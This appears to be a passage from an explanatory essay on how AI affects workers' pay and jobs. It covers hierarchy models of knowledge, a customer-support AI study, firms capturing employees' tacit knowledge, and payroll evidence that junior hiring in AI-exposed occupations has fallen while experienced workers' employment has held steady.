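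In Althoff and Reichardt's model, simplifying tasks narrows pay differences, and they liken this simplification to advisory AI. The narrowing doesn't depend on ranking everybody on a single scale. But they added simplification to the model because of the experiments in which novices gained most, including the Argentine one, so their result adds little independent support.

### One ladder of knowledge

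The hierarchy ranks people and AI on a single scale of knowledge, where anyone higher up can solve every problem that someone lower down can, and more. Suppose a less educated person has knowledge 0.2, a more educated person has 0.6, and the AI has 0.5. Working alone, the two people solve 20 and 60 per cent of problems. With the AI's advice, the first solves 50 per cent and the second still solves 60, so the gap shrinks by three quarters, as it did in Argentina.

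The ladder model implies, however, that the second person gains nothing, whereas the more educated group gained 0.834 standard deviations. This alone doesn't refute the model, because some people in that group may have known less than the AI. But the more educated also wrote more detailed prompts and organised the work somewhat better, according to chat logs, and the model doesn't account for skill at using AI.

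The model also assumes that all firms are alike and that employers can see exactly how much each person knows, so if the person with knowledge 0.9 earns less than 8, another firm will offer her more. That is plausible for expertise in contract law, but not for firm-specific knowledge, where Becker's theory implies that she would have to share the gain with her employer.

In the model, workers also switch roles immediately. In the example with AI at 0.5, nearly half of all workers become experts. In practice, firms would need time to find out which of their junior staff could direct AI agents, and those people wouldn't necessarily get the job.

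### When there are too few tasks

Nobody is unemployed in Ide and Talamàs's main model, because they assume that there are more problems worth attempting than people and AI together can handle, so even novices always have useful work. In an extension, there is more computing power than there are problems to use it on. Everyone who knows less than the AI then becomes unemployed, while those who know more still handle its failures.

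Garicano asks what would prevent this. Firms can create new tasks for AI, but it costs something to turn a messy need into a task that AI can attempt. Somebody has to specify the job, supply the right data and check the result. If this costs C per task, and AI working alone succeeds with probability z_AI, firms go on creating tasks until

C + rent of an AI agent = z_AI

If AI has knowledge 0.5 and creating a task costs 0.2, an AI agent rents for 0.3. A novice whom AI helps earns 0.3 × (1 − 1/12.5), or about 0.28. At a cost of 0.5 or more, new tasks aren't worth creating, so when computing power exceeds the existing tasks, the rent falls to zero and the novice earns nothing. An expert with knowledge 0.9 earns 8 in both cases, because when the rent falls she pays less for AI agents but correspondingly more for the tasks they work on.

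Preparing tasks also depends on knowing the firm. An account manager can say which of three price lists is current and what the customer will accept as a finished plan. Her preparation may be valuable even if the AI does everything that follows better than she would. The ladder leaves out this work because every problem in the model arrives ready to attempt.

### AI that knows more in general but less about the firm

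*The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2024; latest version July 2026) replaces the single scale of knowledge with two kinds. Each problem requires enough of both, and AI is ahead of people in one and behind in the other. The paper leaves the two kinds abstract, but the model fits the account manager's case if one is general expertise, such as pricing or contract law, and the other is knowledge of her firm and its customers.

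Suppose 100 problems divide up as follows.

| Who could solve the problem alone | Problems |
|---|---|
| Both the AI and the account manager | 10 |
| Only the AI | 40 |
| Only the account manager | 30 |
| Neither | 20 |

The AI tries every problem first and solves 50. It passes the other 50 to the account manager, who solves 30 of them, or 60 per cent. If she picked from all 100 problems at random, she would solve only 40 per cent. The AI makes her time more productive by removing many problems she couldn't have solved. This can't happen on a single ladder, where the AI removes only problems she could have solved.

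As before, computing power is plentiful and her time is scarce, so competition among firms makes her pay equal to her success rate (0.6 here) on the problems that AI passes to her.

If the AI gains general expertise, her pay rises. For example, if it learns to solve 5 of the 20 problems that neither could solve, she receives 45 problems and still solves 30, which raises her pay to 0.67.

If the AI learns more about the firm, the effect on her pay depends on which problems it takes over. Suppose it reads the customer's emails and can now solve 3 problems that only she could solve before and 8 that neither could. She then solves 27 of the 39 problems she receives, and her pay rises to 0.69. If the AI instead takes over 9 of her problems and 2 of those neither could solve, she solves 21 of 39 and her pay falls to 0.54. Her pay rises if the AI takes over a larger proportion of the previously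 unsolved problems than of hers.

In the version where her pay rises to 0.69, the firm needs her for 27 problems instead of 30. A test comparing AI alone with AI plus a person would therefore show her contribution shrinking, even though each hour of her time had become more valuable.

So far, she and the AI have worked separately on each problem, but they may also be able to combine their knowledge. The AI could draft contract terms she doesn't understand well enough to write, and she could rule out those the customer would never accept. If they can solve 10 of the 20 remaining problems this way, she succeeds on 40 of the 50 problems she receives and earns 0.8.

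She is now better off but also more exposed to the AI's learning about the firm. If the AI takes over the same 3 and 8 problems as before, the 8 are now problems she was helping to solve, whereas before they would have wasted her time. She succeeds on 29 of the remaining 39, and her pay falls to 0.74. Ide and Talamàs prove that when people and AI can combine their knowledge perfectly, any improvement in the AI's weaker kind of knowledge lowers pay, while any improvement in its stronger kind raises it.

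Better general-purpose AI is therefore good for the account manager's pay as long as it lacks her knowledge of the customer. An AI that learns what she knows threatens her pay, most of all if she already works well with it. The model probably overstates both effects because it assumes her employer shares none of the gain or loss.

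## What happens when a firm can record what its workers know

An account manager's knowledge of her customer protects her pay only as long as AI lacks that knowledge. Firms already record much of what office workers write, and a model can learn from those records without the workers explaining how they do their jobs. The clearest evidence of what happens then comes from a company that sells business software to small American firms and answers their technical questions by chat.

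### An assistant trained on the best workers' chats

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer support workers, most of them in the Philippines. A chat with a customer takes about 40 minutes, and workers spend most of that time finding out what is wrong. The best workers ask more questions before proposing a solution, so they avoid solving the wrong problem.

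In late 2020 and early 2021 the company gave many of them an AI assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. The supplier had trained it further on past chats, labelled with outcomes such as whether the worker solved the problem and how long it took. The training gave more weight to chats by top performers, so the assistant could learn when to ask a question or how to calm an angry customer, although nobody had written rules for either. During a chat it suggested replies and linked to technical documents, and the worker could use, edit or ignore them.

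Workers got the assistant at different times, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues could compare those who had it with those still waiting. Access raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15 per cent on average. The least skilled fifth of workers improved by 36 per cent, while the most skilled fifth showed no clear change. With access, people in their first month solved 0.7 more problems an hour, but those with more than a year's service did not improve. Resolution rates and customer satisfaction fell slightly among the top workers, perhaps because they accepted adequate suggestions when they could have written better replies.

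The chats suggest that novices picked up the best workers' methods. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, the similarity between the chats of low-skilled and high-skilled workers rose from 0.55 to 0.61. A worker's own chats from one month to the next scored 0.67 before the assistant arrived. Novices also kept some of the know-how. When the assistant broke down, people who had used it for a few months and had usually followed its suggestions still finished chats faster than they had before they got it, though these estimates are imprecise. Workers with two months' service and the assistant did as well as workers with more than six months' service and no assistant, so performance that once took several months of experience had become much less scarce.

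Managers chose who got access first, which could have biased the results, but a small randomised pilot gave similar ones. A bigger limitation for the hypothesis is that the company sends each customer to whichever worker is free, so nobody gets to know a customer over the years. The study shows that a firm can copy skill at diagnosing problems and handling people in general, which is tacit in Polanyi's sense, but it doesn't test knowledge like the December rule.

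### Who was paid for the copying

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not mention any payment to the top workers for the use of their chats, but they had no data on individual pay. Managers told them that bonuses made up 20 to 40 per cent of a typical worker's take-home pay and depended on targets such as chats per hour and the resolution rate. Under such a scheme, a worker is paid for her own chats but not for how they help her colleagues.

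The managers thought that bonuses might have risen with the assistant, but warned that companies often raise targets when too many people reach them. Novices could meet a higher target with the assistant's help, but the top workers, whose output had hardly changed, would have to work harder for the same money. The company could also handle the same number of problems with about 12 per cent fewer hours, so some people could lose their jobs unless better service brought in more questions.

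Workers at every skill level, including the best, were less likely to quit if they had the assistant, though the company may have given it first to people it expected to stay. One manager reported that some contact centres now have their best workers review the AI's suggestions and write better ones, which could become a way for workers to earn from their expertise. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a worker's productivity now includes the training data she produces, and that pay may have to reflect this.

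Chat logs weaken the protection that Becker thought skills gave workers, because the company already had its top workers' conversations and did not need their permission.

### What a worker can bargain for

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use the property rights theory of the firm to analyse the problem. The theory starts from the fact that no contract can cover everything in advance, so people have to bargain later over what they produce together. Each side's share depends on what it could do without the other.

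A simplified example with two parties shows the effect. The firm and the account manager together produce 100, and neither can produce anything alone. They split the gain from working together equally, so each gets 50. Then the firm trains an AI system on her records and can produce 80 without her. Only 20 now depends on her cooperation. She gets half of that, or 10, and the firm gets 90. In general,

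worker's pay = A + ½ × (J − A − F)

where J is what they produce together, A is what she could earn alone and F is what the firm could produce without her. The equal split is an assumption, and real wages also depend on rival employers, minimum wages and custom. But the example shows how her pay can fall by 80 per cent while she is as productive as ever and the firm still wants her to stay.

Codification can also affect whether she keeps learning. Suppose getting to know the customer's new managers would take time and effort that she values at 15, and would raise joint output from 100 to 140.

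| What the firm can copy | Her pay if she doesn't learn | Her pay if she learns | Her gain, before the cost of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 70 | 20 |
| Only what she knew already | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| 80 per cent of everything, including what she learns next | 10 | 14 | 4 |

If the firm has copied only what the worker already knew, she is much poorer but has as much reason to learn as before. If it will also copy what she learns next, learning costs her more than she gets back, so she doesn't do it, and she and the firm together lose 25. The firm would be willing to pay the 15 that learning costs, but it can't easily check whether she spent an afternoon learning about the customer.

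Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that AI may weaken people's incentives to invest in their skills. In their formal model, the cause is workers' loss of ownership. Their example is a café manager who studies her neighbourhood's tastes. If she also owns the ovens, she could carry on without the café chain, so learning raises both their joint profit and what she could earn alone. If the chain owns the ovens, she can earn nothing alone and gets less of the benefit of learning. For an employee who never owned the ovens, the table's second row shows the result of their two-party model. The stronger warning applies to her only if firms capture new knowledge nearly as fast as she acquires it.

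### Towards headquarters, or away from it

As long as nobody can separate the café manager's knowledge from her, joint output is highest when she owns the ovens too. This is Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's version of Hayek's case for leaving decisions to the person on the spot. If AI can transfer her knowledge to headquarters, the chain can own both, and it gains from coordinating its cafés. With N identical cafés, of which headquarters can keep track of K, they show that central ownership is certain to be better if

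λ > (N/K) × (1 + α × (N + 1)/(N − 1))

Here λ is the factor by which central coordination raises the value of each side's investment, and α is the share of the pre-coordination value that a manager could realise alone. With ten cafés and an α of 0.5, λ has to be more than 3.2 if headquarters can follow five of the cafés, but 1.6 is enough if AI allows it to follow all ten. AI therefore favours headquarters both by making local knowledge transferable and by letting headquarters process more of it.

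An early case is Mrs. Fields Cookies, which in the 1980s used a central computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples. Its co-founder Debbi Fields said that the shop manager's job was to carry out the plan, not make one. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also note that the four largest US retailers' share of sales rose from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent. This fits their argument, but most of the rise came before language models existed, and large chains have other advantages, such as buying more cheaply. They acknowledge that past trends may not continue.

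Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that headquarters has tacit knowledge too. In a franchise, the people at head office know about marketing and supply chains, while the manual already sets out many of the local decisions. AI could give a restaurant owner the demand forecasts, stock planning and customer analysis that once required a large company, so she might no longer need the chain. He cites an experiment in which individuals with AI developed new products as well as teams without it. His argument depends on AI being widely available, and he notes that 40 per cent of American adults under 65 were using generative AI by late 2024.

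Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that AI can lead to decentralisation instead if head office's knowledge becomes transferable, though they still expect centralisation where coordination matters a lot. Which way knowledge moves also depends on who controls the records. Public AI models contain a good deal of general business know-how, which a small firm can buy for very little. But an account manager can't copy her company's pricing system, although the company can read her emails. Goldfarb's reply is therefore more convincing for people who own or could start a business than for those who intend to remain employees.

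AI can still help an employee by increasing what she could earn on her own. In the two-party example, suppose AI does her bookkeeping and analysis so well that she could earn 10 alone. Her pay at the firm would then rise from 10 to 15. If she could earn more than 20 alone, she and the firm would do better apart, because the firm produces 80 without her and they produce only 100 together.

### Attempts to record work in 2026

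In April 2026, Meta began installing software on its American employees' computers to record mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots. According to internal memos described in Khaleej Times' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026), the data would help train AI agents that could do work tasks on their own. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* quotes another memo, in which Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, described a future where agents "primarily do the work" and employees direct and review them.

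Employees couldn't opt out at first, and more than 1,800 of them signed a petition to end the programme, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). In June Meta let them pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. It suspended the programme the same month (Stan, 2026, *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears*). An engineer had discovered that people across the company could open the data, which included private conversations. Meta has said that taking part would be optional if the programme restarted, but it has not said whether it used the data to train any model.

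This shows that a large employer wanted to learn from its staff's daily work, but not that it succeeded. Meta's stated aim was also modest. It wanted its models to get better at using things like dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts, which have little to do with tacit business knowledge. But the same kind of recording at the supplier would show which files the account manager opens before she phones her customer and which price she types and then deletes.

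In China the discussion has been about copying particular people. In late 2025 Anthropic introduced "skills" for Claude, which are packages of instructions and examples that an AI system loads for a specialised task. The World of Chinese (2026) reports that Microsoft, OpenAI and more than 20 other AI labs adopted the format. Zhou Tianyi, a 24-year-old engineer in Shanghai, then wrote colleague.skill, a tool that turns a colleague's workplace materials into such a package. He wrote it in four hours, according to Global Neighbours' *When employees leave their AI clones carry on working*. Within five days, more than 6,600 people had bookmarked it on the code-sharing site GitHub. The bookmarks show curiosity, but they are weak evidence of how many firms use the tool or how well the copies work.

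A firm whose staff use an AI assistant every day can capture their knowledge without a special programme. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a support worker who rejects the assistant's reply and grants a customer an approved exception for hardship. The system logs both replies, and a quality team turns her reply into a model answer that the assistant can look up. The two replies can also serve as training data on which answer to prefer, and a later assistant may inherit what the AI model learned from them. The case is hypothetical, but each step uses an existing technique.

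The steps matter for any claim she might make. The firm can find her correction, credit her for it or delete it while it is a separate item in a database, but once training has mixed it into the model, nobody can reliably work out how much she contributed or remove it. Ekelhart and colleagues therefore recommend recording who contributed what as it is written, keeping contributions separable where possible, and agreeing on a procedure for when people leave. Without such a procedure, she keeps what she knows but loses the prompts, examples and saved notes she worked with, while the firm keeps using them. In the formula for her pay, F rises and A may fall.

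Company knowledge bases were an earlier attempt to record what workers know, and they missed a great deal. *Hivemind* (2026), which proposes an AI system for sharing tacit knowledge within organisations, attributes this mostly to practical obstacles rather than secrecy. People are too busy to write down what they know, and much of that knowledge is tied to projects and rarely reaches a formal system. AI that takes notes from ordinary work almost entirely removes the lack of time as an obstacle. Knowledge that stayed with workers only because nobody had time to write it down is therefore now the easiest for firms to capture.

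### Holding back, and being paid

Workers who expect a firm to use their knowledge against them may hold it back. *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* (Song, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 61 professionals in sales, marketing, human resources and management. Each did a simulated task from their own field, such as negotiating a contract renewal with a customer who wanted a bigger discount than the salesperson could approve. An AI system then summarised the knowledge in their work, and they decided whether the organisation could reuse it. Song and colleagues told a randomly chosen group that other professionals would use it and told the rest that AI would.

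Participants were less willing to let AI use their knowledge than to let people use it. Those whose knowledge would go to AI expected to lose more control and influence, and commented that they worried about being replaced. Among those who agreed to AI use, fewer released their conversations than their finished work or written reasoning. Participants expected credit and continued control to make them more willing to share, especially with AI, though some preferred to stay anonymous. The study was small, and no participant's job depended on their answers. In practice, an employer may also record the work without asking.

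Some Chinese workers appear to comply with requests to record what they know while withholding the most valuable parts. Within a week of colleague.skill suddenly becoming popular, a tool called anti-distillation.skill appeared. It replaces the real insights in a document with "correct but useless nonsense" and keeps the originals for the employee, according to Caixin Global's *When employees leave their AI clones carry on working* (2026). Another tool helps people identify their hardest-to-replace skills and hand over only standard procedures. In Work in China's *AI clones spark debate on workplace ethics*, Deng Xiaoxian, an AI product manager who built an anti-distillation tool, objects to firms using a person's AI copy indefinitely without paying. The same article points out that employees who write the most detailed reports become the easiest to replace.

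Withholding knowledge works best for a worker who is the only one who has it. If two account managers know the same customer, the firm needs only one of them to cooperate, so the other gains nothing by staying silent. A worker who holds back may also have to avoid the AI tools that would make her faster. Song and colleagues cite research by Cullen and others that models how collective ownership of data could encourage workers to share. Such an arrangement would stop the firm from using one account manager's willingness to share as leverage against the other.

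The two-party example also indicates when a firm could afford to pay for a worker's knowledge. Handing over her knowledge costs the account manager 40, since her pay falls from 50 to 10, and the firm gains exactly 40. If copying only shifts money from her to the firm, no price makes both of them better off. But if the copy also helps ten colleagues produce 5 more each, the firm could pay her the full 40 and still be ahead by 50, before any raises for the colleagues. The customer-support company was in this position, because the best workers' methods made hundreds of others more productive. It could probably have paid for those methods. Because it already had the chats, it didn't need to, so a worker's best time to ask for payment is before the recording starts.

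Some people now have the job of teaching AI what they know. *Global Neighbours* describes Xu Kejia, a Stanford student who took an internship writing animation scripts at a large Chinese technology company and found that her real task was to teach an AI system to write them with more feeling. She said the people who train such a system may be the first it makes obsolete. Pay for this work can compensate people for the knowledge they hand over, but the income lasts only if the AI keeps needing more.

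### What is hard to record

Workers whose knowledge changes quickly have some protection, because the firm's records lag behind. If each fact about a customer stays true for a year and takes a month to reach the records, the AI lacks a twelfth of the current facts at any time. If the facts stay true for only two months, it lacks half. But if software transcribes every call overnight, the delay falls to one day in sixty and the AI lacks less than 2 per cent. Rapid change protects the account manager mainly when she learns the news somewhere that nobody records, such as over lunch. Old records can also mislead. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that the software company's products were fairly stable, and that in a faster-changing business AI might either spread new practices sooner or keep recommending outdated ones.

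Knowing how to handle rare cases gives a worker less protection when the firm can pool records from many workers. At the software company's usual pace of 2.4 chats an hour, a full-time support worker would see a technical problem that comes up once in 2,000 chats about every five months. The 3 million chats in the study would contain about 1,500 examples. In line with this, the assistant saved the most time on moderately rare problems, about 14 per cent, compared with about 10 per cent on the most common ones. It made no suggestion where it had too little data. The account manager's customer renews only once a year and nobody else in the firm has negotiated with them, so the firm has no colleagues' records to pool. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect even this kind of advantage to shrink as AI gets better at learning from a few examples.

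Trust is harder to copy than good manners. The assistant's training favoured replies that expressed empathy, and when workers used it, customers' messages became markedly friendlier and their requests to speak to a manager fell by almost a quarter. An account manager whose main asset is a warm tone therefore has reason to worry. But if her customer tells her about a coming reorganisation because she has kept secrets for six years, the firm can't get the same information by recording the meeting, since the customer would notice and say less. Participants in Song and colleagues' experiment gave sensitive information as a reason for withholding conversations, and Meta's leak shows that the worry is reasonable.

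Some knowledge takes shape only when a person applies it. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) notes that people usually need tacit knowledge to interpret written instructions and adapt them to a real case. The account manager may not know how she would respond to a demand for a 20 per cent discount until she hears how the customer asks for it, so no interview could extract her answer beforehand. But if she works out her reply with an AI assistant, her choices leave a record. Ekelhart and colleagues observe that the suggestions a worker accepts and rejects can reveal judgement she never put into words. After enough negotiations, the firm might predict the account manager's answer without knowing her reasons.

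A firm also cannot copy a solution that nobody has found yet. At the software company, even the top workers followed the assistant's suggestions more often over time, although it made them only slightly faster and slightly lowered the quality of their chats. Brynjolfsson and colleagues saw no decline in the assistant during their study, but they worry that future versions will have fewer original solutions to learn from. Bonuses for chats per hour make this worse, because a worker who spends an extra 20 minutes finding a better answer to a new problem loses money, even if the assistant later suggests her answer to a thousand colleagues.

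## Whether experienced workers gain jobs or are only spared losses

Firms that need experienced workers' knowledge and can't yet copy it have a reason to compete for those workers. But a firm that stops recruiting beginners also ends up with a more experienced staff, even if it hires no additional experienced workers and gives none of them a raise. A widening gap between young and old workers is therefore weak evidence that experienced workers gain from AI. They gain only if their own jobs or pay are better than they would have been without it.

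### Payroll records up to June 2026

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) provide the best-known evidence in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, first circulated in August 2025 and revised a year later. They use anonymised records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers, to follow a fixed set of firms that together employ 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers. They sort occupations into five groups by AI exposure, using GPT-4's ratings of how susceptible each occupation's tasks are to automation by language models.

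Employment in these firms grew by about 6 per cent between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and June 2026. It grew more slowly in the most exposed group, by about 4 per cent, but there was no sign of widespread job loss.

Workers aged 22 to 25 did much worse in exposed occupations. Their employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. If their exposed jobs had kept pace with the less exposed ones, every 100 in 2022 would have become 110. Instead there were 89, and

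1 − 89/110 = 0.19

which is the 19 per cent shortfall that Brynjolfsson and colleagues report.

Nearly half of the 19 per cent difference comes from growth in less exposed jobs, so the figure doesn't mean that AI destroyed 19 per cent of young people's exposed jobs. Some of that growth may consist of people who looked for an exposed job first. A graduate who becomes a care assistant because nobody will hire her as a programmer widens the gap twice, since exposed jobs have one fewer worker and less exposed jobs have one more. Total employment in this age group fell by only 2 per cent.

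For older workers, the table compares growth in the most and least exposed groups of occupations, in percentage points. The last column adjusts for the share of graduates in each occupation.

| Age | Most exposed minus least exposed | Allowing for education |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −17.9 | −9.1 |
| 26–30 | −4.8 | −4.5 |
| 31–34 | −1.4 | −1.5 |
| 35–40 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| 41–49 | +3.1 | 0.0 |
| 50 and over | −0.9 | −2.9 |

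Only the −17.9 estimate is clearly different from zero, and the −9.1 is borderline. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10 per cent, but people in less exposed jobs had similar growth, so this growth is not evidence of a gain from AI. On this evidence experienced workers were spared a loss, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest gain. The estimate for people in their forties has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, so it is consistent with anything from a 3 per cent loss to a 9 per cent gain.

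A small sign of a gain appears when Brynjolfsson and colleagues replace the exposure ratings with Anthropic's data on how people use Claude. Occupations with one standard deviation more automation had about 10 per cent lower employment growth for the youngest workers and no clear difference for those over 40. Occupations with one standard deviation more augmentation had 2.4 per cent higher growth for people aged 41 to 49 and 1.5 per cent for those over 50. This fits the idea that AI complements experience. But Anthropic's labels don't measure demand for workers, and occupations where people think problems through with Claude may have been growing for other reasons.

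Young workers lost ground because firms hired fewer of them, not because firms dismissed more. The rate at which young workers left exposed jobs fell at least as much as it did in other jobs. The 19 per cent therefore mostly reflects people who were never hired, while those already employed mostly stayed in their jobs.

### How the estimate has changed, and where it applies

The first version of the study (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) already reported that experienced workers' employment in exposed occupations was stable or growing. It found a relative decline of 13 per cent for young workers, using data to July 2025, and a revision with data to September raised this to 16 per cent. The new figure of 19 per cent is not comparable with these, because only the earlier figures adjust for changes affecting each firm as a whole. By the new measure, the shortfall was already 15 per cent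 in July 2025.

Under the first version's rules about which firms to include, the estimate for the most exposed group has shrunk from −11.7 log points to −5.3, which is indistinguishable from zero, while the estimate for the next most exposed group has grown from −10.5 to −12.8. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute these changes to improvements in how they match job titles to occupations. The new pattern is still awkward for an AI explanation, because an effect of AI should be largest where exposure is highest.

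The gap is also much larger in ADP's firms than in the country as a whole. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs fell behind that in the least exposed by 13.2 points in the ADP data, but by only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The two sources nearly agree in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. They differ in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows exposed jobs growing faster than others. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey explain some of the difference. The ADP data probably describe office work in larger companies, where most account managers work, fairly well, but are a poor guide to the whole labour market.

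### What each explanation predicts for senior staff

Fewer jobs for beginners could mean that AI does their work, or that it raises demand for experienced people, as the economist Joshua Gans suggested in 2025. *Will AI Replace Juniors* (2026) describes how this could happen. Senior staff used to supply judgement and supervision while juniors carried out the tasks. If seniors can delegate the tasks to AI and check the results, they have less reason to work with juniors.

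Higher productivity doesn't guarantee more senior jobs, because a firm that has no use for more sales plans needs fewer account managers to produce the same number. Gans's interpretation therefore depends on demand for the extra work.

| Effect of AI | Hiring of beginners | Jobs for experienced people | Their pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does beginners' work, little else changes | Falls | Little change | Little change |
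| Makes experienced people more productive, and firms can use the extra work | May fall | Rise | Rises |
| Makes them more productive, and firms can't use the extra work | Falls | Fall, perhaps slowly | Flat or lower |

*The Capability Transfer* (2026) models something close to the last row. When it assumes large productivity gains, it produces a gap of about 20 per cent between junior and senior employment, close to the payroll figure. With gains of the size found in experiments, the gap is 1 per cent. In both cases, firms need 17 to 31 per cent fewer seniors by the middle of 2026 than they did in 2022. Firms wait for people to leave instead of dismissing them, so the number of seniors employed falls by only 7 to 14 per cent. But payroll data show senior employment flat or rising, so the model roughly matches the gap while wrongly predicting a fall in senior employment. Either firms found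 uses for the extra work or the productivity gains were smaller than the model needs.

The payroll data on jobs fit the table's top row best, but the data on pay are more mixed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in how base pay changed across ages and levels of exposure. Among people who stayed with the same firm, pay grew somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs, and not just for the young. Among older recruits, starting pay grew modestly faster in exposed jobs.

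This is nearly the opposite of what we would expect if AI had made tacit business knowledge more valuable, since the stayers have that knowledge and the recruits do not. Becker's theory partly explains how this could happen even if the knowledge did become more valuable. A firm can keep most of the gain when no rival would pay for what the worker knows, whereas recruits bring general skills that several firms want. Base pay also leaves out bonuses, commission and shares, so an account manager whose commission doubled would show no change in these data.

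### Firms that adopted AI

Occupational exposure shows where AI could be used. Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't gives more direct evidence of its effects, but because firms choose whether to adopt it, the two groups may already differ in other ways.

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) uses the online résumés of 65 million American workers at more than 280,000 firms. It counts a firm as an adopter if the firm had advertised for people to integrate generative AI into its work. Six quarters after such tools began to spread in early 2023, junior employment at adopters was 7.7 per cent lower relative to other firms. Senior employment grew faster at adopters than elsewhere, but it had done so for most of the previous decade, so adopters seem to be the kind of firm that was adding senior people anyway. The drop in junior jobs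 was a break with the past, so it is better evidence of an effect of AI than the growth in senior jobs.

The best evidence of an actual gain comes from *How Does AI Change Labor Demand* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026), which analysed 1.25 billion job advertisements and 154 million employment records from 41 countries. It compared foreign affiliates of AI-adopting companies with similar affiliates of other companies. This design helps because a head office's decision to adopt AI is less likely to depend on how business is going at one branch abroad. The junior share of staff fell at the adopters' affiliates, mainly because the number of senior employees rose. Senior employment also shifted towards AI-exposed occupations, as one would expect if Gans's reading is right.

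According to Business Standard's *AI adoption driving hiring, but mostly for senior-level roles* (2026), senior employment at adopting companies rose by 6.7 per cent over five years, while junior employment fell by 3 per cent. The senior gain is real but modest, at a little over 1 per cent a year. A firm that began with 50 people at each level would end with about 53 seniors and 48 or 49 juniors. Its junior share would fall from 50 to 47.6 per cent, with about two thirds of that fall due to the added seniors.

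Senior employment at adopters could rise in two ways without experienced workers as a group having more jobs. First, an adopter might recruit them from a rival that doesn't use AI. The comparison would then count the same move as a gain for one firm and a loss for the other, while the total stayed the same. That would help reconcile this study with the payroll data, where experienced workers in exposed occupations make no gains. The people recruited would still benefit, since they presumably wouldn't move for less money.

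The other possibility is that firms relabel junior jobs as senior. *Will AI Replace Juniors* suggests that firms may add formerly senior tasks to junior jobs, and cites a study in which the junior software vacancies that remained after ChatGPT's release required more experience than before. If a firm then calls such a job "senior", its count of senior workers rises and its count of junior workers falls without any hiring.

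Evidence on one tool gives less support to the idea that AI creates extra demand for experience. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) examines firms that adopted GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. The share of junior technical hires who went into coding-heavy jobs fell from 72 per cent before adoption to 52 per cent after, while the share for experienced hires rose only slightly, from 69 to 74 per cent. Juniors' share of hires fell from 57 to 45 per cent in coding-heavy jobs but rose from 54 to 68 per cent in other technical jobs.

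These percentages imply that firms hired about 78 experienced people for every 100 juniors before adoption and 86 afterwards. If the number of experienced hires stayed the same, junior hiring fell by 9 per cent overall, dropping by about a third in coding-heavy jobs and rising by about half in the others. So firms seem to have shifted junior hiring away from coding more than they replaced juniors with experienced workers. The paper also suggests that firms may be using the time Copilot saves experienced engineers to give them a wider range of tasks, which could mean more work for the same pay.

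### Two studies of Denmark

Researchers in Denmark can link surveys of AI use to official records of everyone's pay. Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, identified firms that first used AI in 2023 and compared each one with the employment path it was already on. Two years later, employment at adopters had fallen 6 per cent further below its earlier path than employment at non-adopters, and by late 2025 the gap was 11 per cent. The whole gap came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent staff, which hired less but did not lay off more people. Employment was 25 per cent below trend in AI-exposed occupations and 7 per cent below in others.

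Wages didn't respond. Small firms are where one would expect a lot to depend on what two or three people know and never wrote down. If AI had made the remaining staff of these firms much more valuable, and the staff could bargain for a share of that value, their pay should have risen somewhat. A general raise for those who stay therefore looks unlikely, though an average can hide a raise for the one person who knows the customers.

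Bonin and colleagues attribute only about a quarter of the decline in AI-exposed industries to adoption by the firms themselves. An earlier Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard linked workers' own reports of using chatbots to official earnings records and found no net effect on earnings or hours. Denmark also had a decline in early-career jobs in exposed occupations, but firms that had adopted chatbots did not drive it. The same pattern in American payroll data may therefore not be an effect of AI either.

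The effects on earnings may be small partly because workers made limited use of the chatbots. Even in Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbot use and provided a company version and training, only 28 per cent of workers used them daily and 19 per cent reported saving more than an hour a day. Humlum and Vestergaard's data also come from an early period, before AI agents could do long tasks alone. The Danish central bank's figures extend later, and they show the employment gap nearly doubling between the two-year mark and the end of 2025.

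### Average employment and average pay

Studies of whole economies generally find that AI has had little effect on employment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no discernible relationship between AI exposure or adoption and overall employment. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm in the past three years. The executives surveyed expected it to cut employment by 0.7 per cent over the next three.

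Neither result contradicts a large loss for young workers. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the payroll sample, so even a 19 per cent shortfall in their exposed jobs barely changes the total. A gain of 2 or 3 per cent for some experienced workers would also be too small to show up in a national average, and executives would probably not notice it either.

Unlike experienced employees, freelancers usually know little about any one client's business. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study of an online marketplace in which writers' monthly earnings fell by 5.2 per cent within four months of ChatGPT's release. Another study found 24 per cent more demand for freelance machine-learning programming after the release. Those programmers were outsiders too, so being an outsider evidently doesn't hurt freelancers whose general skill is in short supply.

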